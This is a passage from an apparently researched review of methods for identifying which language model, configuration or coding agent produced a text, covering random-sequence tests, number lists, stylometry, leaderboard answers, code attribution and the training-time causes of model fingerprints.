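FLIPS's accuracy across the 237 configurations of 25 models was 60.1% with 8 sequences, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. Richardeau and colleagues trained LLMmap, an older method that uses eight ordinary text questions, on the same configurations, and it reached 33.4% at best. LLMmap's designers meant it to recognise a model whatever its settings, so this comparison favours FLIPS.

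Most of FLIPS's errors were small. It chose the wrong language model only 1% as often as random guessing would, so it named the right model for roughly 99% of the samples. The system prompt was the hardest part to identify. FLIPS correctly identified a prompt that told the model to be unhinged and harmful 86.2% of the time on average, but it could tell apart two prompts that differed only in whether they called the user conservative or liberal just a little over half the time.

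Mild quantization was also hard to detect. At temperature 1 and without a system prompt, the method detected 4-bit quantization 86.6% of the time and 8-bit quantization 60.7% of the time. 4-bit quantization discards more of each weight, so it presumably changes the model's probabilities more.

Similar configurations also explain why FLIPS does so badly when the source isn't on the list. For 90.9% of the samples from missing configurations, the candidate FLIPS picked differed from the true source in just one setting, so the sample looked like a slightly odd example of a known configuration. When the researchers also removed these similar configurations from the list, the area under the curve for detecting samples from unlisted sources rose from 0.69 to 0.85. FLIPS is therefore better at detecting an unfamiliar model than an unfamiliar setting of a familiar one, though it still makes many errors.

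Differences in reply length contributed little to the accuracy. Cutting every sequence to its first 100 symbols reduced it only from 75.7% to 71.4%. The choice of symbols mattered somewhat more, with accuracy ranging from 70.7% for the worst of the 31 pairs to 81.7% for the best.

### The FLIPS correction

The first version of the FLIPS paper, from June 2026, reported 96.2% accuracy from eight sequences. In November, the team published a correction showing that most of this accuracy came from a mistake in handling the data. With the mistake removed, the original method was right only 24.6% of the time.

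Some NIST tests give no result when a sequence fails their starting conditions, for instance when one symbol is far more common than the other. Only 2% to 3% of the values were missing, but about three quarters of the samples had at least one missing value. The original code filled each gap with the average for that configuration, which it calculated before separating the training sequences from the test sequences. Each configuration therefore had its own filler value, which appeared in both training and testing. The classifier could identify a configuration from that value without learning anything about the biases in the model's output.

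Three researchers at another laboratory, Marco Romanelli, Georg Pichler and Pablo Piantanida, reported the error. The revised version fills gaps without using the label, adds 28 statistics and trains on more sequences. Together, these changes bring accuracy at eight sequences back up to 60.1%.

The correction also removed an apparent link between how random a model's sequences are and how accurately the model is identified. In the corrected data, the rank correlation between the two is −0.06, or practically none. In the first version, models with less random sequences seemed easier to identify because those sequences failed the starting conditions more often and so contained more of the filler values. A strong bias may not be enough to identify a model if other candidates share it, and even nearly random sequences may have an unusual pattern that helps identify their source.

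In July, Zhang and colleagues tested FLIPS against their own method on the six Qwen3 models and found almost identical accuracy from one reply, 92.1% against 92.7%. They ran this comparison before the error was corrected, so the FLIPS score may be too high.

### One list of 294 numbers

A single reply can be enough if it is long and each number is chosen from a wide range. Meng and colleagues ask for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355. The prompt tells the model to choose each one by first instinct, without using tools, counting upwards or correcting the list afterwards. The collection, NumPrint, contains 5,036 replies from 51 models to Chinese, Japanese and English versions of this request. Nearly all of the models are recent, and they include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

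The classifier has two main parts. One calculates 944 statistics, including how often each number appears, how often each final digit appears and how large the jumps between neighbouring numbers are. The other is a small neural network that reads the numbers in order. A final step combines their outputs.

Given one reply at a time, the combined classifier identified the right model for 701 of 756 test replies, or 92.7%. Random guessing among the 51 models would be right 2% of the time. Always answering "GPT-6 Luna" would be right 13.4% of the time, because some models contributed far more replies than others. Accuracy rose to 96.1% with two replies from the same model and to 97.4% with five.

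Linear discriminant analysis, a much simpler method that separates groups with flat boundaries, did almost as well as the full classifier. It reached 91.3% using the same 944 statistics, a difference of 11 test replies. The part of the classifier that reads order reached 87.4% on its own, while LSTMs, a standard type of sequence network, reached at most 39.3%. Well-chosen counts therefore contained most of the identifying information.

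An earlier open-source program, lm-detector, used the same general approach. It calculates 429 statistics from a list of numbers and combines linear discriminant analysis with a search for the nearest known examples. Its original version used 128 numbers. When Meng and colleagues extended it to all 294, it reached 88.9%.

A few numbers are much less useful than a few hundred. Using only the first part of each list, the researchers obtained these results:

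| Numbers used | Right model |
|---|---|
| 32 | 50.3% |
| 64 | 70.6% |
| 128 | 83.6% |
| 192 | 88.4% |
| 256 | 91.4% |
| 294 | 92.7% |

A sample of 32 numbers can cover at most 9% of the range from 1 to 355, so it shows little about which numbers a model overuses. Picking the right model from 51 candidates half the time is still remarkable, but it isn't reliable enough to support an accusation.

The models in the table were all asked for 294 numbers, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone asked for only 32. A different request could change the models' choices from the start. This may be why accuracy rises with length here but had no consistent relation to length in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who varied the request.

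### Errors between close relatives

With one reply, the classifier made 55 mistakes, and in 37 of them it confused two models from the same developer. It identified the right developer 97.6% of the time from one reply and every time from four replies.

More replies didn't always help the classifier distinguish closely related models. It mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash in 57% of tests with one reply and 78% of tests with four. Extra replies reduce random errors, but they can't correct a classifier that consistently favours the wrong candidate. The training data contained about twice as many lists from Gemini 3.8 Flash as from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may have contributed to this bias. Results improved for other pairs. For example, the rate at which the classifier mistook GLM-5.3 for GLM-5.2 fell from 14% to zero with five replies.

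Several of these percentages are based on very few lists. Gemini 4 Argon had only six lists in the test set, so one mistake lowered its score by 17 points. The results are strong evidence that developers differ, but weaker evidence about any particular pair of releases.

### The model or the way someone collected its answers?

The main doubt about NumPrint is whether the classifier learned to recognise only the models or also the conditions in which their lists were collected. Meng and colleagues collected the lists through various interfaces and didn't control the system prompts, temperature, reasoning settings or earlier conversation. If most of one model's lists came from a chat website and most of another's from a programming interface, the classifier could partly be distinguishing the two interfaces.

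In FLIPS, classifiers could often tell apart configurations of the same model from random symbols alone, so system prompts and sampling settings leave traces in this kind of text. A chat website usually adds a long system prompt, so a classifier that had learned the combination of model and website might fail when a customer tested the same model somewhere else.

Earlier messages could have a similar effect. The NumPrint prompt includes an instruction not to reuse number sequences from earlier in the conversation, which suggests that some conversations contained more than one list. Related lists could then have ended up in both the training and test data. The researchers removed lists whose first 64 numbers were identical, but this wouldn't remove lists that were only similar.

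Such effects probably don't explain the whole result. The prompts came in three languages, many models have dozens of lists, and the classifier tends to confuse closely related models, as expected if it had learned the models' real habits. But related models may also share an interface, which could cause the same confusion. A better test would train the classifier on lists from one interface and have it identify the same models from lists collected through another. Meng and colleagues recommend collecting lists under controlled conditions to find out how well the fingerprints carry over.

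Zhang and colleagues checked whether their classifier was recognising punctuation or reply length instead of the random choices. After they removed the 35 features that described format and length, their best sequence requests still performed almost perfectly with eight replies. This doesn't rule out the same shortcut in NumPrint, but it shows that random symbols can identify a model without help from formatting.

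### What each method needs and delivers

The scores don't show which method is best, because the tasks differ. FLIPS is the less accurate of the two classifiers, but it is meant to identify a model's exact settings as well as the model. Bruckner's error rate is for a yes-or-no check of one claimed identity. NumPrint's 92.7% applies only when the true source is among its 51 candidates.

The amount of text required differs just as much. NumPrint needs one reply, while a FLIPS check with 32 sequences involves about 16,000 symbols. Bruckner's full test needs 600 separate queries but only one word from each. A customer who can send cheap automated requests might reasonably choose Bruckner's approach, while someone with a single chance to question a chatbot would be better off asking for a long list of numbers.

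All of them need reference answers from every candidate, and someone has to collect new ones when a developer updates a model. A match can also be much less reliable than the accuracy suggests if impostors are rare among the services tested.

| Method | Text needed for one check | Reference data for each candidate | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | 600 one-word answers | 600 one-word answers | 165 models | 7.3% equal error rate |
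| FLIPS, by Richardeau and colleagues | 32 sequences of about 500 symbols | About 300 sequences | 237 configurations of 25 models | Right configuration 76.6% of the time |
| NumPrint, by Meng and colleagues | One list of 294 numbers | 29 to 469 lists | 51 models | Right model 92.7% of the time |

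## Can ordinary prose identify the model, and which features give it away?

Asking a model for 294 random numbers can identify it only while someone can still query it. Existing ordinary prose, such as an essay or a product review, can also identify the model that wrote it, often from a single passage, because models differ in wording, layout and choice of content.

### Naming one of five chatbots

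Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat models had written a response. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 11,000 responses to the same prompts from UltraChat, a varied collection of dialogues and instructions. The researchers trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

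The researchers built the classifier from a text embedding model, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. They added a layer that converts the list into a score for each candidate, then trained the network on the labelled responses. The classifier used at most the first 512 tokens of each response.

The classifier picked the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two candidates, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%, depending on the pair.

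The researchers repeated the test with four small open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Accuracy was 96.3% for the post-trained versions and 87.3% for the base models, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap doesn't measure the effect of post-training alone, because the base models continued web text while the post-trained versions answered prompts, and the sampling settings also differed.

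Closely related models were harder to separate, as they were with random numbers. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%. The classifier distinguished the 14-billion-parameter version from the 72-billion one with 85.5% accuracy, but from the 32-billion one with only 63.1%.

A classifier might do well by learning how each model handles one kind of prompt. To check this, Sun and colleagues collected responses to four prompt sets, including two from real chatbot conversations, and tested each classifier on the sets it hadn't seen. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%. The lowest scores all came from testing on LMSYS-Chat, one of the sets of real conversations. Even a classifier trained on LMSYS-Chat reached only 91.8% there, so most of the shortfall comes from the harder test set rather than the change of prompts.

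Sampling settings left much weaker traces than the choice of model. When the classifier compared Llama 3.1 responses from four common sampling methods, two at a time, its accuracy was 50% to 60%, where chance is 50%. With five temperatures from 0 to 1, its accuracy was 37.9%, where chance is 20%. FLIPS can detect such settings in long random sequences, but they seem harder to detect in ordinary prose. That should help an investigator who doesn't know a text's temperature.

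### Which parts of the text carry the signal?

Sun and colleagues then removed or scrambled parts of the responses to see which features the classifier depended on. They trained a new classifier on each altered version, so the results show how much identifying information that version still contains. A classifier trained only on unaltered text could do much worse on the altered text.

| What the classifier received | Five chat models | Four base models |
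|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Much of the evidence that identifies a model is in its word choice. When the words were shuffled, destroying the grammar and the argument, the classifier still identified the right chat model almost nine times in ten. When the letters were shuffled, which removes the words as well, accuracy dropped to about twice the chance rate. The models use individual letters at almost identical rates, but they differ even on very common words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models.

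For the formatting test, the researchers kept the headings, bold and italic text, lists and code blocks, and replaced all other text with "xxx". Chat models were easy to recognise from the formatting alone. ChatGPT (here GPT-4o) tended to start each numbered point with a bold phrase, while Claude used plain lists and often no bold text. Base models mostly write plain text, so their formatting reveals little.

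The classifier benefits from formatting but doesn't depend on it. When the researchers told the four small assistants to avoid all formatting, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. When they limited answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy was 93.0%.

From the first token alone, a classifier could identify which model wrote about half of the responses from the chat models and the small assistants. ChatGPT, for instance, often began with "Certainly". Accuracy rose with more text up to about 256 tokens, then levelled off.

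The rewriting tests are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini paraphrased, translated or summarised every response, so the final wording all came from the same model. Accuracy stayed above 90% for paraphrases and translations, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the responses also differs between models. The Chinese translations are better evidence for this than the paraphrases, because they can't retain the original English phrasing. But a translation can keep the headings, lists, order of points and amount of detail, and formatting alone gave 73.1% accuracy. The summaries removed most of that structure, and accuracy fell to 58.1%, which is still almost three times the chance rate. The content of a response therefore does seem to help identify the model, though less than the paraphrase results suggest.

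To describe these differences in words, the researchers showed ChatGPT 35 pairs of responses with the models' names hidden. It described its own responses as detailed and heavily structured, and Claude's as concise and direct. Claude, Grok and Gemini gave similar descriptions when they did the same task.

### Identifying a model by counting words

Much simpler methods can achieve most of the same results. Stylometry counts function words such as "the" and "of", which appear in texts on any subject, and n-grams, which are runs of *n* words or characters. "According to" is a two-word n-gram. Another approach replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the quick answer" and "a strange idea" both become determiner, adjective, noun. Counting those patterns captures habits of sentence construction without the vocabulary of the topic.

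Sun and colleagues tested a classifier that counted single words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those that were frequent in one response but rare in the others, and added up the evidence they gave for each model. It picked the right chat model 85.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a neural network given the same kind of text without punctuation.

With the simple method, anyone can see which phrases matter. "Certainly", "such as" and "overall" were among the phrases that pointed to ChatGPT, while "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. Gemma's included "let me" and "know if", which come from closing offers of further help. These patterns are from 2024 models, and later versions may not show them.

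A common way to compare two profiles is Burrows's Delta. For texts *A* and *B* and *n* words, it is

Δ(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*f<sub>i</sub>*(*A*) − *f<sub>i</sub>*(*B*)| / *σ<sub>i</sub>*

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the frequency of word *i* and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is its standard deviation across all the texts in the comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation stops the most common words from dominating the result.

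As a small example, suppose a batch of essays on health misinformation comes from either Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3 14B. The contraction counts for the two models are the ones Rudnicka and Juzek published for essays on the same subject, and the counts for the unknown batch are invented. All counts are per million words.

| | Negatives such as "don't" | Forms such as "it's" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,358 | 153 |
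| Qwen3 14B | 226 | 1,961 |
| Unknown essays | 1,300 | 200 |
| Standard deviation across models | 421 | 2,147 |

The standard deviations come from five of the six models in the newer of the two collections. They exclude Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses so many contractions that it would outweigh the other five. The distance from the unknown essays to Gemini is (58/421 + 47/2,147)/2 = 0.08. The distance to Qwen is (1,074/421 + 1,761/2,147)/2 = 1.69, so Gemini is a much better match. The two models' overall rates of contraction are not very far apart, at about 1,560 and 2,260 per million words, but they contract different words.

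Two features are far too few to identify the model behind a short text. A 200-word passage from Gemini 3 Flash would contain 0.27 contracted negatives on average, so most such passages would have none. Stylometry therefore needs long samples or many common words, preferably both.

### An idiolect for each model

Rudnicka and Juzek use such counts to argue against treating "AI language" as a single variety. Much of what researchers have written about it may really describe ChatGPT. They cite a survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in which only 15 of 44 studies of machine-written text covered more than one model family.

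They prefer the word "idiolect" to "style" because a writer can choose a style for an occasion, while an idiolect emerges from a history of using language and stays fairly stable across topics. In an earlier study, Rudnicka compared texts about diabetes from ChatGPT and Gemini. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a Delta of 0.92 from the full ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the Gemini set. The first figure is lower than it would be for separate texts, because the full ChatGPT set included the tenth being compared with it.

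The newer study has a better test of stability. Rudnicka and Juzek took texts by six models from a collection that other researchers had published in 2024, and gave the same prompts to six further models in 2026. They compared how often each model used the 150 most frequent words, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the samples differ most. Two new runs of Mistral 7B were at almost the same point and fairly close to the original 2024 run, so a model's profile is repeatable.

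The main direction of variation, which accounted for 37.6% of the total, separated old models from new ones, regardless of who had made them. The older models used words such as "information", "individuals" and "significant" more often, while the newer ones used more "because", "truth" and "not". The only model in the 2026 collection that fell on the older side was Mistral Nemo, which came out in mid-2024.

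Models therefore seem to share the stylistic trends of their period but also have individual habits, and Rudnicka and Juzek accept both points. Their evidence for idiolects comes from samples of 10,000 words on one topic. It supports the idea that each model has a stable profile, but it doesn't show that one short answer is enough to identify the model.

### Similar ideas in different words

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) stress how alike the models are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They converted the answers into embeddings and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

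Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly compared it to a river.

How striking these numbers are depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to unrelated ones. They found that even when two answers to the same prompt used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72.

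This explains much, but not all, of the similarity. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, and pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often. Nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers to the same prompts. People might also favour the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time.

The two studies also can't show whether models are becoming more alike. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original study's models and in 80.5% of the answers from 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. However, the two groups had no models in common and received slightly different prompts.

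Models can be told apart even when they express similar ideas. Choosing the river, like choosing "oak" as a tree, doesn't help identify a model, but two models that both choose it may still introduce, phrase and format it differently. Sun and colleagues measured the overlap in individual words between responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.66 for two responses from the same chat model and 0.50 for responses from different ones.

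The Hivemind data support the same conclusion. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if each model's answers were completely separate from the others', and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the source made no difference. The answers therefore still cluster considerably by model.

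Similarity between models matters more when the true source isn't one of the candidates. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers with one model left out, then tested them on that model's responses. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

### What has held up on newer models

Ko and colleagues reran Sun and colleagues' method on more recent text from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained it on the oldest of four versions in each family and tested it on all four. They also compared it with their own method, ATLAS.

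| Test passages | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New subjects and newer versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The original finding has clearly held for model versions the classifier was trained on. Accuracy falls only a little when the subject changes, but much more when the text comes from a new version of the model. This fits Rudnicka and Juzek's finding that word use changes between model generations at different companies. Classifiers of this kind therefore need regular retraining.

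An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the families in its training data, which may include quirks that disappear in the next release. ATLAS loses less because it instead adapts a small language model to predict each family's text, then measures how well each adapted model predicts every token of an unknown passage.

It also limits the influence of any single token. Suppose there are only two families, and family A's model gives a token a probability of 20% while family B's gives it 10%. A scores 1 for that token and B scores 0.5, the ratio of the two probabilities. If B's probability were one in a million, B would score almost 0, but B can't fall more than one point behind A on any token. Ko and colleagues found that this limit raised accuracy on newer versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

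Without any special training, the latest chat models can identify which model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. They showed the texts one at a time to five current models and asked who had written each, without examples, web access or a list of candidates.

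| Model making the judgement | Right company: Anthropic, Google or OpenAI text | Right company: text from the other eight | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first column is remarkable for a test with no candidate list, but it measures only how often a model recognises text from the three big companies, not how far to trust an answer of "Claude". The three best judges also attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues suggest that those models may have learned Claude's habits from its output. Someone who doesn't know where a text came from would have to allow for other models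 that write like Claude.

How often Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model correctly depended heavily on that model's age. It was right for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025 and for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. When it was wrong, it usually named an older model from the same company. A judge that relies on its training presumably needs to have seen a lot of text by or about a model to name it.

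Desai and colleagues also asked the judges for their reasons and combined them into a profile of each company's models. According to the judges, GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably, uses dry wit and has understated endings. Gemini uses many adjectives and clichés, and its news articles contain invented sources and quotations. GPT leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

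The reasons a judge gives are weaker evidence than the experiments with altered text, because a judge may cite the spaced dashes when something else led to its answer. Removing the dashes and asking again would better test whether they matter.

### Anonymous answers on leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as LM Arena show users answers from two unnamed models and ask which answer is better. The votes are supposed to depend only on the answers, so it matters whether a user can recognise the models.

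*InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested a detector on answers that Cho and Kim collected from 12 models. Given two answers to the same request, the detector had to pick the one from a chosen target model, so guessing would be right half the time. On requests from leaderboard users, it was right 90.8% of the time for GPT-4o, 94.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simply counting how often each word appeared reached 71% to 89%, so the more complex method helped most where ordinary vocabulary was least distinctive.

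This task is easier than naming an unknown model because one of the two answers was known to come from the target. Leaderboards also include unreleased models, for which no reference answers exist. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers asked such models who they were and used the replies to match 64 of them to 10 providers. They could not identify another 14. Some of the 64 matches may be wrong, since models often misidentify themselves.

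### Computer code

Code has to follow strict rules and do a particular job, but its names, comments, layout and order of steps can still vary with the programmer or model that wrote it. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) tested attribution on C programs. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports 94.5% accuracy in telling apart programs by five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. It also warns that attribution will become harder if models' coding habits converge.

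A classifier trained on code may learn what a program does instead of which model wrote it. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) describes a network that represents function and style separately so that it can classify by style alone, much as a classifier of prose might ignore an essay's topic.

Coding agents use language models to edit whole software projects. They propose changes in pull requests, which combine code with a title, a description and short messages explaining each step. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier using 41 features identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines the share of an agent's pull requests that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that agent that are right. Multi-line messages helped identify Codex, and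 long descriptions helped identify Copilot.

Agents often sign their work, for example with a line that begins "Generated with", which would make them trivial to identify. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) removed such lines from the same pull requests, along with links and the agents' names. This lowered the score by only 0.026, to 0.96 out of 1, so identification didn't depend mainly on the signatures. That score gives more weight to agents with more pull requests, and Codex alone had 65% of them. When all five agents counted equally, the score was 0.84.

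The code added almost nothing to the signal from the descriptions and messages. This seems to conflict with the results for C, but the tasks are different. A pull request usually contains fragments of code that have to fit into an existing project, whose conventions may hide the agent's own. Ghaleb's method also read at most 4,000 characters of the added code, using networks that had not been trained to tell agents apart. Finally, some agents, including Cursor, let users choose between models from several companies, so two pull requests from one agent may contain code by different models.

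## Where do the differences between models come from?

Models have habits that their developers presumably didn't choose, such as which numbers they pick most often and how often they write "the". These habits could come from the training text, the model's size, the settings of the training run, post-training or chance. Models from different companies usually differ in all of these. To separate the causes, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect and see whether a classifier can still tell their text apart.

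Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, gave base models the first 50 characters of many web pages and let each model continue for up to 512 tokens. They then used two classifiers to identify which model had written each text. One only counted how often each token appeared, while the other was a neural network that also took token order into account.

### Six public models

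The first experiment used six public models of about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2, Falcon, Pythia and Sarashina2. The neural network identified the right model 85.0% of the time and the token counter 49.2%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

Many of the clues look like leftovers from the training data. Heading marks pointed to Mistral, the word "Category" to Pythia, and strings such as "XXXX" to Sarashina2. Web pages often use such strings to mask a telephone number or email address. But the six models also differ in architecture and training settings, so the data may not explain the whole 85%.

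### Habits copied from the training text

Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested the role of training data more directly in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. They trained a classifier to distinguish passages from RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, three training datasets drawn from the same public archive of web pages. It classified 89.76% of new passages correctly. They then gave it text from three base models, each trained on one of those datasets. It identified the right dataset 89.15% of the time, although its own training had included no model output. The models must therefore have reproduced the quirks of their datasets.

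Some of these quirks are simple. The software that extracted the text for DCLM-Baseline often put blank lines between sentences, and FineWeb-Edu contains mostly educational pages. Others are hard for people to see. Two machine learning researchers could tell passages of FineWeb from passages of C4, another web dataset, only 63% of the time, while a classifier was right 88% of the time. Two companies that both train on web text can therefore end up with distinguishable models if they clean and filter it differently.

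### Models trained on the same text

Suzuki and colleagues then trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The network's accuracy fell to 55.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Next they fixed the size at 1 billion parameters and changed one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, weight decay or random seed. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The random seed starts the software's random number generator, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training texts.

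The last column of the table puts the network's scores on a common scale, from 0% for guessing to 100% for a perfect score. The rescaled score is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the accuracy and *c* is the chance rate.

| What differs between the models | Chance | Token counts | Neural network | Network's score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and settings | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% | 82% |
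| Size | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% | 33% |
| Learning rate | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 24% |
| Random seed | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% | 19% |
| Weight decay | 33.3% | 37.9% | 43.0% | 15% |
| Initial weights only | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 10% |

The learning-rate result may partly reflect quality, since the classifier may have been recognising a weaker model. The model trained with the lowest learning rate scored 46.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the other 1-billion-parameter models scored 50.5% to 53.8%. The three models trained with different seeds were almost equally good, so quality doesn't explain the result for them.

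For those three, the network did little better than the token counter, which suggests that chance mainly changes how often a model uses particular words. The order of the training texts seems to matter more than the initial weights, because the token counter did about as well when only the order differed as when both differed. Early texts may influence all later training, or the last texts may affect the model most, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

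### Longer training brings models closer

These differences can shrink with more training. Suzuki and colleagues extended the training to one trillion tokens and tested the models at six points during it. Accuracy in identifying the models fell as training went on, both for models that differed only in data order and for those that differed only in initial weights.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared copies of Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, that differed only in their seed. For the first 16 training steps, every copy gives all tokens roughly equal probability. By step 256 the copies have learned how common each word is, and their predictions are very similar. Then each starts using context in its own way, and their predictions diverge sharply until about step 2,000. After that,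 copies of the larger models slowly become more similar again, but copies of the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

The copies agreed most on frequent words and function words, and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Counting function words, as traditional stylometry does, is therefore probably a poor way to distinguish models that differ only in their random seed.

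All of these models are small by current standards, with at most 1 billion parameters. If the trend continues, chance should matter even less in large models with long training runs, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Preferences before any training

A transformer favours some tokens over others even before training, when its weights are still random. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The next token it chose most often came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a purely random draw. In a larger version, the model created from one random seed chose the same token for 6% of the inputs, and the model created from another seed chose a different token for 10%.

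The main cause is the activation function, an operation that the network applies to the numbers inside its layers. ReLU, a common one, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because the results are never negative, even unrelated inputs produce somewhat similar outputs. The next set of random weights turns what these outputs share into a particular direction, and tokens whose vectors point that way get high scores. In a simplified network, the average cosine similarity between unrelated inputs is 1/π, or 0.32, after one layer and approaches 1 as layers are added. With tanh, a function that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the average similarity stays at zero.

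Attention, the part of the network that combines information from different positions in the text, makes the effect stronger. Before training, it roughly averages the vectors of the tokens it has seen. Averaging keeps what the vectors share and cancels much of the rest. If two vectors have similarity *ρ*, the similarity between two averages of *T* vectors is

*ρ* / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*T*)

With *ρ* = 1/π and 128 tokens, that is 0.98.

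The strength of the bias depends heavily on the architecture. In a small untrained model built like Llama 2, no token was the top choice for more than 0.09% of the inputs, which is only slightly more than chance would produce.

### Tracing a trained model to its initial weights

Training changes these preferences almost completely, but a faint trace remains. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang et al., 2025) compared an untrained model with later versions of itself. For each of the tokens with the strongest initial bias, it tested whether the random inputs that raised the token's probability in one version also tended to raise it in the other. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only about 0.006, but it stayed above the level for unrelated models throughout training.

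Their test feeds the same random inputs to two models and finds the output positions that both score lowest on average. It calculates the correlation at each position and checks whether the correlations as a group are higher than those between two tables of random numbers. The test doesn't need the untrained original, so it can compare two finished models.

At a 1% significance threshold, the test linked each of the researchers' four trained models to its own initial weights. It didn't link any of them to the initial weights from another seed, even though all four had seen the same texts in the same order. It also linked Llama 2 to CodeLlama, which had received 500 billion tokens of further training.

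For ordinary derivatives, the test performs about as well as older methods. On a benchmark of 58 models, its area under the curve was 0.992, compared with 0.995 and 0.994 for two methods that compare weights directly. It outperformed other methods in harder cases. After Tong and colleagues continued training one of their models on computer code, the test was the only one of the five methods they tried that still identified the model's origin.

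The test needs far more access than a customer normally has. The tester must put random vectors directly into the network, bypassing the tokenizer, and read either the scores for the whole vocabulary or the network's internal values. Someone with both sets of weights can do this, but not someone with only a text or a chat window. A correlation of 0.006 also seems far too weak to explain a habit as strong as answering 42 most of the time.

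### How large is each cause?

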